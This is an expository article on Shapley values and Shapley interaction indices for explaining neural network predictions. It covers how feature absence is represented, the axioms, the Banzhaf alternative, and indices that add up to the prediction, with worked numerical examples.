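# Shapley interaction indices for neural networks, and whether games with graded participation capture partly active features

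## Treating a model's features as players in a game

Shapley interaction indices measure how much two or more features of a machine-learning model contribute jointly, beyond their separate contributions. They extend the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the model's features as the people and its output as the proceeds. A feature can be a word in a text, a column in a table, a patch of an image or a unit inside a neural network.

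A film review example in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) shows why scores for groups of features are useful. A sentiment model rates the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, but rates it as negative when the word "never" is hidden. "Fails" is negative on its own and "never" is nearly neutral, so the positive effect comes from combining them. A method that gives each word one score cannot represent that combined effect separately. Kang and colleagues point out that such methods give both words positive scores, and a reader who takes the scores at face value will conclude that the model treats "fails" as a positive word.

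Scores for pairs can also help explain why two models disagree. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, ran "this movie was not bad" through DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, and through a simpler convolutional network. DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, while the convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, the pair "not bad" had a positive effect even though "bad" alone had a negative one. The convolutional network mostly picked up negative pairs such as "movie bad". One sentence is weak evidence about either model, but it does show that a list of word scores can leave out the effects of word pairs.

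### From a model to a game

A game here is a function $v$ that assigns a number to every set of players. Each set $S$ is called a coalition, and $v(S)$ is its worth. The players are the model's input features. If the features are the words of a six-word sentence, there are $2^6 = 64$ coalitions, including the empty one, and the worth of each is the model's output when only those words are present.

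Absence is harder to define for a feature than for a person, because a neural network needs something in every input slot. Whoever builds the game therefore has to decide what the model receives in place of a missing feature. Even for text, practice varies. Kang and colleagues replace the missing word with a mask symbol. *SVARM-IQ* (2024), a paper on estimating interactions quickly, removes absent words, which shortens the sentence. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep the slot but set the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, to zero. These choices can produce three different games from the same sentence and model.

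*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares the three usual choices for features in general. Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input being explained, and $x_S$ is the part of $x$ that belongs to coalition $S$.

The simplest is to pick a baseline: a reference input $x'$ whose values stand for absent features. Then

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\text{rest}}).$$

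According to Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, common baselines are all zeros, the data average, or something suited to the input, such as a blurred copy of an image. Using a baseline takes one run of the model per coalition, but the results can depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

Alternatively, one can repeatedly draw values for the absent features from the data and average the model's outputs, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X'_{\text{rest}})]$. This method defines absence by the marginal distribution. The draws ignore the values of the present features, so the model may have to score combinations that never occur, such as an adult's height with a toddler's weight.

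Conditional absence avoids that by averaging only over cases that agree with $x$ on the features present: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. This is hard in practice because, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, the conditional distribution is usually unknown, and one has to estimate it for many coalitions.

The marginal and conditional versions agree when features are independent of one another. When features are dependent, the two versions can differ greatly, as in an example from Sundararajan and Najmi. A model has two features, $a$ and $b$, but computes $b^2$ and ignores $a$. Nearly all the data consist of two equally common cases, $(a,b) = (1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The case to explain is $(5,5)$, which is very rare and for which the model outputs 25. The problem is to find the worth of the coalition containing only $a$.

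- With $(1,1)$ as the baseline, it is worth 1, because $b$ falls back to 1.
- With marginal absence, it is worth about 2.5, the average output over the data.
- With conditional absence, it is worth 25, because the only case with $a = 5$ also has $b = 5$.

So the conditional game gives $a$ credit for carrying information about $b$. An analyst of the data may want this, but it is a distraction for someone asking what the network computes from its inputs. For that question, a baseline or the marginal distribution looks like the better choice.

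Researchers have no agreed convention for choosing between conditional and marginal absence. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values* calls the conditional version standard. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that SHAP, the framework that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, started with conditional absence, but that later work mostly moved to marginal absence, which the most common software uses. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value that represent absence differently, and none came out best on every measure. In 3,735 case reviews they collected from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, no version made the reviewers more accurate, although the explanations made them more confident.

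### The Shapley value

Once there is a game, the Shapley value divides its total among the players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it through a random queue. The players arrive one at a time, every order being equally likely, and each gets credit for the change in worth at the moment of arrival, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, where $S$ is the set of those already there. This change is the player's marginal contribution to $S$, and the Shapley value is its average over all orders. For a game with $d$ players,

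$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ the number of players in $S$. The fraction is just the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$: there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange those ahead and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those behind.

Here is a game with three features, small enough to work through by hand:

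| Coalition | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Features 1 and 2 are worth 1 each alone and 4 together. Feature 3 adds nothing alone and nothing to either of the others, but when both are present it lowers the output by 1. Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
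|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5/3** | **5/3** | **−1/3** |

The three values add up to 3, the worth of the full coalition. That is no accident. It is the first of four axioms that, as Shapley proved, only this rule satisfies:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the worth of everyone together minus the worth of nobody.
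- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value, as features 1 and 2 do here.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the worth of any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

(Shapley's own list had three. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the original wording, in which a single axiom covers both efficiency and the players who add nothing.)

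The uniqueness proof has given the Shapley value much of its authority in machine learning, probably more than it should. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) object in *Beyond Shapley Values* that the axioms govern only how a game's value is divided, not whether the game was a sensible choice. The model that computes $b^2$ illustrates the problem. Under conditional absence, the coalitions $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ and $\{a,b\}$ are each worth 25 and the empty one about 2.5, so each feature gets 11.25. Feature $a$ gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. This violates no axiom, because $a$ is not a null player in that game.

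Even when the game is a good one, Shapley values don't show how much of a player's share comes from interaction with other players. Shapley's 1967 paper describes a market in which some traders own a right glove and others a left one. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worth nothing. With one trader of each kind, each gets 50 cents. Two people who each bring 50 cents of their own and have nothing to trade also get 50 cents each. The values are identical, but only the glove game involves interaction. The same problem occurs with a model that predicts house prices. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, the guide to the software package shapiq, explains the predicted price of a house near San Francisco. Longitude and latitude both get positive Shapley values, but a breakdown by pairs attributes latitude's share entirely to its combination with longitude.

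Effects can even cancel out. Janizek and colleagues consider a network whose output is, in round numbers, 1 when exactly one of two features is on and 0 when both or neither are. The first feature added raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. Averaged over both orders, each feature's Shapley value is zero, the same as for a feature with no influence.

### Mixed differences and dividends

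To catch what the single scores miss, one can ask whether a feature's contribution changes when another feature is there. The mixed difference of features $i$ and $j$ does this. It is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither, while the other features stay as they are:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The glove market gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, which is a synergy because the two players add more together than separately. The network with the cancelling features gives $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$, and any negative interaction like this is called a redundancy. If the features do not interact, the result is zero.

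In the three-feature game, features 1 and 2 have two mixed differences, one for each state of feature 3. The mixed difference is $4 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 2$ without feature 3 and $3 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 1$ with it. The pair has a synergy in both cases, but feature 3 halves it. Because the mixed difference can depend on which other features are present, a Shapley interaction index summarizes the pair's interaction as one number, a weighted average of the mixed differences over all coalitions of the other features.

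The representation of absence matters as much here as it did for single scores. For the model that computes $b^2$, marginal absence correctly gives $a$ and $b$ a mixed difference of zero. Conditional absence gives $25 - 25 - 25 + 2.5 = -22.5$, which indicates a large redundancy between $a$ and $b$ even though the model uses only $b$.

The economist John Harsanyi found another way to take a game apart. In 1959, as Dehez (2015) recounts in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, he gave every coalition a dividend: the part of its worth that no smaller coalition accounts for. One computes dividends from the bottom up. A single feature's dividend is its worth alone (when the empty coalition is worth zero, as here). A pair's dividend is the pair's worth minus the dividends of its two members, and so on upwards, each time subtracting everything that smaller coalitions inside the group have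 already contributed. Written out in one step, the dividend of coalition $S$ is

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

which mathematicians also know as the Möbius coefficient. For the three-feature game the results are:

| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dividend | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

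Features 1 and 2 have a dividend of $4 - 1 - 1 = 2$, the same as their mixed difference with feature 3 absent. A lemma in Dhamdhere and colleagues implies that any pair's dividend equals its mixed difference when no other feature is present. The lemma also explains the −1 at the end of the table, which is the change in the pair's mixed difference, from 2 to 1, when feature 3 is added. The dividends inside a coalition always add up to its worth.

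Harsanyi showed that the Shapley value is what results when every coalition divides its dividend equally among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

Feature 1's Shapley value is the sum of its own dividend of 1, half of the dividend of 2 for features 1 and 2 together, and a third of the dividend of −1 for all three features: $1 + 1 - 1/3 = 5/3$, as before. Feature 3's value is −1/3, its share of the dividend for all three. These single scores hide the interactions. Only 1 of feature 1's 5/3 comes from the feature alone, and the other 2/3 comes from groups.

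An equal split may not make sense for features. It appeals as a fair rule when the players are people, but fairness does not apply to words, and Il Idrissi and colleagues find it unclear what the equal split means for a model. The dividends do not depend on how they are split.

### Features that are neither present nor absent

Mixed differences, dividends and Shapley values all use the model's output only for inputs where each feature is either fully present or fully replaced. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and call it natural for many problems, such as those where a word is either in the sentence or not. It is less natural for the brightness of a pixel or for blood pressure, and even less so for a unit inside a network, whose activation can lie anywhere between zero and its maximum. Sarpong and Commey describe masks with entries between 0 and 1, which blend each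 feature with its reference value, and a network returns an output for every blend. Two networks with three features can therefore give the same outputs for all eight coalitions but different outputs for every blend in between.

Game theorists have long studied games in which each player has a level of participation instead of being simply in or out. Is such a level a good description of a partly active feature? And does an interaction index computed from such a game still reflect what the network does at partial levels?

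## The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index comes from decision analysis. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Derivative of functions over lattices*, introduce the idea with a decision maker who scores options from 0 to 1 based on two criteria. If an option scores 1 only when it meets both criteria, the criteria are complementary and their mixed difference is +1. If meeting either one is enough, they are substitutes and the mixed difference is −1.

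With more than two criteria, there is a separate mixed difference for every state of the other criteria, so we have to choose how to average them. The Shapley interaction index is one such average. According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal's *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, the game theorist Guillermo Owen defined it for pairs in 1972. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it in 1993 while studying how criteria interact. Michel Grabisch extended it to larger groups in 1997, and in 1999 he and Marc Roubens published a set of axioms that only this index satisfies.

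### The formula

The mixed difference of three features is the change in a pair's mixed difference when the third feature joins. Larger groups follow the same pattern. For a group $G$ and a coalition $S$ of other features,

$$\Delta_G v(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq G} (-1)^{|G|-|L|}\, v(S \cup L).$$

The index is a weighted average of this quantity over all coalitions of the other features. With $d$ features in total,

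$$I(G) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus G} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-|G|)!}{(d-|G|+1)!}\; \Delta_G v(S).$$

The weights come from the same random queue as the Shapley value, except that the members of $G$ arrive together as a unit. There are then $d-|G|+1$ arrivals, and each weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before the group. In *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens give an equivalent procedure, which draws a size for $S$, with all sizes equally likely, and then draws a coalition of that size at random. If $G$ is a single feature, the formula gives the Shapley value.

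In the three-feature game from the previous section, each pair leaves only one other feature, which is either absent or present. Each state gets a weight of one half.

| Group | Mixed difference, other feature absent | Other feature present | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −1 | (no other feature) | −1 |

The signs mean the same as for a single mixed difference, except that they describe an average. Features 1 and 2 have a synergy, and feature 3 has a redundancy with each of them.

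But the −0.5 for features 1 and 3 needs some care, because those two features do nothing to each other when feature 2 is absent. The dividends show where the score comes from. Grabisch proved in 1997 that

$$I(G) = \sum_{T \supseteq G} \frac{m(T)}{|T|-|G|+1}.$$

Features 1 and 3 have a dividend of 0 as a pair, and the group of all three features has a dividend of −1. The index adds half of this −1 to each pair's score, so features 1 and 3 score −0.5, entirely because of the three-way effect. Features 1 and 2 have a dividend of 2 as a pair, so they score 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

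### The axioms, and why they leave one index

Grabisch and Roubens used five axioms:

- Linearity: as for the Shapley value, but for the indices of groups too.
- Dummy: a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount as its own score, and every larger group containing it gets zero.
- Symmetry: renaming or renumbering the features changes nothing.
- Efficiency: as for the Shapley value, and only for the scores of single features, not for pairs or larger groups.
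- Recursion: the index of a group is the index of the group without feature $j$, computed with $j$ always present, minus the same index computed with $j$ always absent.

The proof starts from linearity, which makes the index of a group a weighted sum of the worths of coalitions, so only the weights remain to be found. Consider a pair $i$ and $j$ in a game where $i$ changes nothing. By the dummy axiom, the pair's index is zero whatever worths the remaining coalitions have, so the weight on $S \cup \{i\}$ must cancel the weight on $S$ for every $S$ without $i$. The same holds for $j$. For any $S$ containing neither player, the coalitions $S \cup \{i,j\}$, $S \cup \{i\}$, $S \cup \{j\}$ and $S$ must therefore have weights $p$, $-p$, $-p$ and $p$, and their weighted sum is $p$ times the mixed difference. By symmetry, $p$ can depend only on the size of $S$ and the number of players.

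For single features, efficiency determines the remaining numbers and gives the Shapley value. Recursion then defines the index for pairs from the index for single features, the index for triples from the index for pairs, and so on. In the three-feature game, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 2.5 when feature 2 is always present and a Shapley value of 1 when feature 2 is always absent. The difference, 1.5, is the interaction index for the pair shown in the table.

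Grabisch and Labreuche explain an equivalent version of the recursion that is easier to picture. Merging features 1 and 2 gives a single feature with a Shapley value of 3.5. This is the sum of feature 1's value without feature 2, which is 1, feature 2's value without feature 1, which is also 1, and their interaction, which is 1.5.

Without recursion, efficiency no longer singles out one interaction index, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out. For example, Marichal and Roubens devised the chaining interaction index, which also agrees with the Shapley value on individual features. It assigns $G$ the fraction $|G|/|T|$ of each dividend, so the pair of features 1 and 2 gets $2 - 2/3 = 4/3$ instead of 1.5.

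Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursive axiom "tailor-made" and offer a replacement. They define a partnership as a group whose members have no effect until all of them are present, and they propose that its interaction should equal the value it would have as a single player. Given linearity, symmetry and a dummy axiom for partnerships, this axiom is equivalent to the recursive one. It is also easier to defend for a network, because if a unit fires only when both of two inputs are on, it makes sense to score those inputs as one player.

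### Do the axioms suit a model?

The axioms were a response to questions about players and criteria, and each needs a fresh defence when the players are features.

Symmetry is the least controversial axiom, since the numbering of the inputs should not affect an explanation. An analyst who knows something about causes may still have reason to relax it. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) do this by counting only some orders of arrival, for example those in which causes come before their effects. This helps with questions about the world that produced the data, but seems unnecessary for someone who only wants to know what the network computes.

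The dummy axiom is also reasonable. If a model only adds a feature's effect to everything else, that feature should not appear in any interaction. But whether a feature counts as a dummy depends on how the analyst represents absence, which causes problems when inputs are correlated.

Linearity is harder to judge. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls its additive part "mathematically convenient", because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. The sum does have a meaning for models. If an ensemble averages several networks, linearity lets an analyst average their explanations too. Kumar and colleagues also show that, without linearity, a rule can give every influential feature the same score and still satisfy the other axioms for single features, even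 for a linear model whose coefficients are very different.

Still, linearity does not carry over to the nonlinear functions that networks often apply to their outputs. Suppose a classifier's log-odds start at −4 and each of two features adds 2, so the features do not interact in the log-odds. The probability is about 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, which gives a mixed difference of 0.28. Whoever computes the index has to choose whether to explain the log-odds or the probability, and the axioms provide no basis for that choice.

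Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) replace linearity with monotonicity in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*. Monotonicity requires a group's index to be larger in one model than in another if the group's mixed difference is at least as large for every coalition and larger for at least one. This looks like a weaker requirement than linearity, and is perhaps more natural for comparing two models.

Efficiency is the hardest axiom to justify. Unlike money, a prediction doesn't have to be fully divided among the features, and according to *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, there is no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact. Efficiency also fails to justify the weights used for interactions. Recursion gives a pair among $d$ features the weights that a single feature would have among $d-1$. Those weights are used for single features because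 they make the scores add up to the prediction, but the Shapley interaction indices of all groups do not generally add up to it.

Efficiency also makes scores depend on how the input is divided into features. Patel and colleagues consider a text processor that keeps "isn't" as one token and another that splits it into "is" and "n't". Ideally the scores of the two parts would add up to the score of the whole, but with Shapley values they may not. In the three-feature game, the scores of features 1 and 2 total 10/3 when the features are separate and 3.5 when they are merged. Kumar and colleagues find a similar effect with conditional absence when a dataset gains an exact copy of one of its two features. The copy changes the other original feature's score as well, even though the predictions are the same.

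### The Banzhaf interaction index

The main alternative gives up efficiency and weights all coalitions equally:

$$I_B(G) = \frac{1}{2^{\,d-|G|}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus G} \Delta_G v(S).$$

Roubens introduced the Banzhaf interaction index in 1996, building on John Banzhaf's measure of voting power. In the three-feature game, it gives the single features 1.75, 1.75 and −0.25. These values sum to 3.25 rather than the full worth of 3, but the values for features 1 and 2 sum to 3.5, the same value they get when merged. Patel and colleagues make this consistency under merging an axiom. The Banzhaf interaction index is the only one that satisfies it together with symmetry, monotonicity and the condition that the index of all features together equals their dividend.

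The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices agree on every pair in a three-feature game, because both give equal weight to the two possible coalitions of the remaining feature. They can differ when there are more features. With twelve, a pair has ten others, which form 1,024 coalitions. The empty coalition gets 1/11 of the Shapley weight and 1/1,024 of the Banzhaf weight, while coalitions of four to six features get 27% and 66%. If a model outputs 1 only when all twelve features are on, and 0 otherwise, each pair has a Shapley interaction index of 1/11 and a Banzhaf index of 1/1,024, so how important a pair looks depends largely on the index used.

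The Banzhaf index has a second justification that involves no axioms. Suppose one approximates an on/off game by a polynomial with terms for single features and pairs, choosing the coefficients to minimize the squared error summed over all coalitions. The coefficient of each pair is then its Banzhaf interaction index. Grabisch and colleagues proved the corresponding result for groups of any size, extending work by Hammer and Holzman. With $x_i$ equal to 1 when feature $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the best fit to the three-feature game is

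$$-0.125 + 1.25x_1 + 1.25x_2 + 0.25x_3 + 1.5x_1x_2 - 0.5x_1x_3 - 0.5x_2x_3.$$

It misses all eight worths by exactly 1/8, because it has no term for the three-way effect.

Marichal and Mathonet (2014), in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, show that a simpler fit gives the same number. Averaging the output over the two states of feature 3 gives 0 with neither feature 1 nor feature 2 on, 1 with only one of them on, and 3.5 with both on. The mixed difference of these averages is 1.5. Both fits use only the corners, where every feature is fully on or fully off, so a small error there is not evidence of a small error elsewhere.

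### When a positive score does not mean synergy

If a pair's mixed difference is positive for every coalition, both indices are positive. The reverse is not true, because an average can hide opposite signs. Take $f = 2x_1x_2 - 4x_1x_2x_3$, with every feature going from 0 to 1. Features 1 and 2 have a mixed difference of 2 without feature 3 and −2 with it, so their index is zero even though they interact strongly in both cases. Fujimoto and colleagues warn against reading a zero index as an absence of interaction. It means only that the simultaneous interaction of all the group's members averages to zero.

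The choice of average can change the sign of the index. Suppose a pair in a four-feature game has a mixed difference of 3 when neither or both of the other features are present, and −4 when exactly one is. The Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for both, which gives about +0.67, a synergy. The Banzhaf weights are all 1/4, which gives −0.5, a redundancy. Reporting the smallest and largest mixed differences alongside the index would reveal such cases, at least when there are few enough coalitions to compute them.

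#### Groups of three or more

For larger groups, the sign is unreliable even when there is nothing to average. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (Aleandri and Dall'Aglio, 2025) compares three voting rules for the same three voters, plus a fourth voter who has no influence. Depending on the rule, a bill needs the votes of all three, any two or any one of them to pass. A network could compute the same functions from three features. The table adds to the paper's comparison the mixed difference of two of the voters, without and with the third.

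| Votes needed | Pair, third voter absent | Pair, third voter present | Three-way Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Any one | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The three-way index gives the same score to three voters whose votes are all necessary as to three voters who are perfect substitutes. It measures how much a pair's interaction changes when the third member joins, and the change is +1 in both cases. When all three votes are necessary, the first two voters can pass the bill together only if the third joins them, so their mixed difference rises from 0 to 1. When any one vote is enough, the first two are redundant with each other, and their mixed difference starts at −1. It rises to 0 when the third voter joins, because the bill then passes whatever the other two do.

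A positive three-way score can therefore mean that a synergy has appeared or that a redundancy has disappeared. We can safely call a positive mixed difference between two features "synergy", but with three features we first need to check the pairs within the group.

Aleandri and Dall'Aglio propose a different measure for larger groups. They split the group into two blocks, take the mixed difference of the blocks as if each were one player, and average over the possible splits. This gives 1, 0 and −1 for the three rules, which matches the intuitive order from cooperation to competition. But this measure can miss interactions too, because cooperation and competition often cancel, as they find in standard examples such as symmetric majority voting.

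#### Correlated inputs

When features are correlated, a negative score under conditional absence may describe the data and not the model, as the model that computes $b^2$ showed. The information the features share can also hide a real synergy. Suppose a model computes $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, where each feature is 0 or 1, and the input to explain is $(1,1)$. With a baseline of zero, the mixed difference is $3 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 1$, which is the coefficient of the product, so the model has a synergy.

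Absence can also be represented conditionally. Suppose each feature equals 1 with probability 1/2 and the two always agree. Either feature then reveals the other, so each is worth 3 alone, and both together are also worth 3. The empty coalition is worth 1.5, the average output. The mixed difference is $3 - 3 - 3 + 1.5 = -1.5$. If the features are independent it is 0.25, and if they agree in exactly four cases out of seven it is 0. The same model's synergy therefore appears as a synergy, a redundancy or no interaction, depending on how much information the features share.

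In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) study this problem with conditional absence. They prove that Shapley values cannot distinguish interactions due to synergy from those due to shared information, and argue that interaction scores built on the same decomposition have the same limitation. They give a real example of each kind using additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature and can represent interactions only if terms for groups of features are added.

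In data on hourly demand for rental bikes, the effect of the hour depends on the type of day, because people ride at different times on workdays and weekends. Enouen and Liu treat this interaction as synergy. An additive model without interactions had a normalized error of 17.4%. Adding a limited set of interactions reduced it to 6.23%, slightly below a neural network's 6.59%.

Their example of redundancy comes from predicting which of seven kinds of tree covers a plot of land. Altitude and soil type are both informative, but their information overlaps because some soils occur only high up and others only low down. The additive model reached 72.4% accuracy without interactions and 82.2% with them, compared with 80.4% for a neural network.

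The gain from interactions looks much the same in both datasets, so an analyst can't tell from better accuracy alone which kind is present. The tree example is probably a mixture. An additive model can fit an additive relationship even when the features are correlated, so a gap of almost ten percentage points suggests that the features also combine non-additively.

Using a baseline instead keeps the data's correlations out of the score, but like marginal absence, it can give the model combinations of feature values that never occur. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, one column is the product of two others, so changing one of the three alone can create an impossible row. An interaction computed from such rows correctly describes the function but may have little to do with any prediction the model makes in use.

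#### Synergy in information theory

In information theory, synergy is the information about an outcome that two variables provide together but neither provides alone. It is a property of a probability distribution over many cases. It can disagree completely with the Shapley interaction index, which measures changes in the size of an output, usually for one input.

An example is the network with the cancelling features, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two features is on. If the features are independent and each is on half of the time, knowing one gives no information about the output and knowing both determines it, which information theory describes as a pure synergy of one bit. However, with both features off in the baseline and both on in the input, the mixed difference is −2, as before, which indicates redundancy. If the baseline has only feature 2 on and the input has only feature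 1 on, the mixed difference is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = +2$. The index therefore changes sign with the baseline even though the information-theoretic synergy is still one bit.

When a model adds two features that are always equal, the features are fully redundant, because either one alone provides all the information about the output. Their interaction index with a fixed baseline is still zero.

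## Interaction indices that add up to the prediction

A model's Shapley interaction indices can add up to far more than its output. For example, a model with four features might output 1 if all four are present and 0 otherwise. Its only non-zero dividend is 1, for the set of all four features. By Grabisch's formula, each pair has an index of $1/(4-2+1) = 1/3$ and each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. The four features total 1 and the six pairs total 2, so together they add up to 3, while the model's output with all features present is 1.

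Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that the Shapley values already add up to the whole output, so including the interaction scores gives the right total only if those scores sum to zero. The excess can grow with the number of features. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that if a model outputs 1 when all $d$ features are present and 0 otherwise, the pairwise scores alone total $d/2$.

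Each score is an average mixed difference, and such averages need not add up when the groups overlap, so the mismatch isn't an error in the index. But people who read explanations often want to know how the model got from its baseline output to its prediction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that a fixed total gives the scores their meaning. A score of 0.3 for a pair then means that the pair's interaction moved the output by 0.3. Without a fixed total, a reader can still rank the pairs but can't tell how much of the prediction they account for. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues also call a fixed total desirable in machine learning, and say that the right way to extend the Shapley value to interactions is an open question.

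### Three repairs

Each repair starts with a maximum order $k$, the size of the largest group that gets a score. Efficiency now means that the scores of all groups up to size $k$ add up to the output minus the baseline output. With $k = 1$ all three repairs give the Shapley values, and with $k = d$ they all give the dividends. For $k$ between 1 and $d$, many indices satisfy linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency, so each repair adds its own condition. The example below uses $k = 2$.

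#### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the Shapley interaction index for groups of size $k$ and adjust the scores of smaller groups. With $k = 2$, each feature gives up half the score of every pair it belongs to:

$$\Phi_i = \phi_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I(\{i,j\}).$$

For any order, the score of a group $G$ is

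$$\Phi(G) = \sum_{\substack{K \subseteq N \setminus G \\ |K| \le k-|G|}} B_{|K|}\; I(G \cup K),$$

where $B_0, B_1, B_2, \ldots$ are the Bernoulli numbers $1, -\tfrac12, \tfrac16, 0, \ldots$ These are the coefficients that make the total come out right. Bordt and von Luxburg define the index by this construction and give no separate axiom for it. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) calls it k-SII.

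In the four-feature example, each pair's value stays at 1/3. Each feature belongs to three pairs, so its value becomes $1/4 - \tfrac12 \cdot 3 \cdot \tfrac13 = -1/4$.

#### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues give each group smaller than $k$ its dividend. A group $G$ of size $k$ gets

$$\frac{k}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus G} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \Delta_G v(S).$$

This average also comes from the random queue, with $S$ as the set of features already there when the first member of $G$ arrives.

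The additional axiom, interaction distribution, applies to a model that outputs a constant when every member of a group $T$ is present, and 0 otherwise. It requires that any group inside $T$ that is smaller than both $T$ and $k$ get zero credit. In the example, every single feature therefore gets 0. Efficiency requires the credits of the six pairs to add up to the output of 1, and symmetry gives each pair 1/6. The uniqueness proof applies the same argument to groups of every size and uses linearity to combine the results.

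#### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues treat the scores as coefficients of a polynomial that should approximate the game. They choose the scores $E(T)$ to minimize

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} E(T)\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

and require an exact fit for the empty coalition and the full one. Unlike the equal weights behind the Banzhaf interaction index, these depend on a coalition's size. For four features, they are 1/4 for each coalition of one or three features and 1/8 for each coalition of two. Tsai and colleagues prove that only this weighting produces a best fit that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency.

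In terms of dividends, the solution is

$$E(G) = m(G) + (-1)^{k-|G|}\frac{|G|}{k+|G|}\binom{k}{|G|}\sum_{\substack{T \supset G \\ |T| > k}} \frac{\binom{|T|-1}{k}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k+|G|}}\; m(T).$$

In the example, a pair gets $\tfrac24 \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac35 = 0.3$ and a single feature gets $-\tfrac13 \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac{3}{10} = -0.2$. Solving the least-squares problem directly gives the same two numbers.

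#### The results side by side

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

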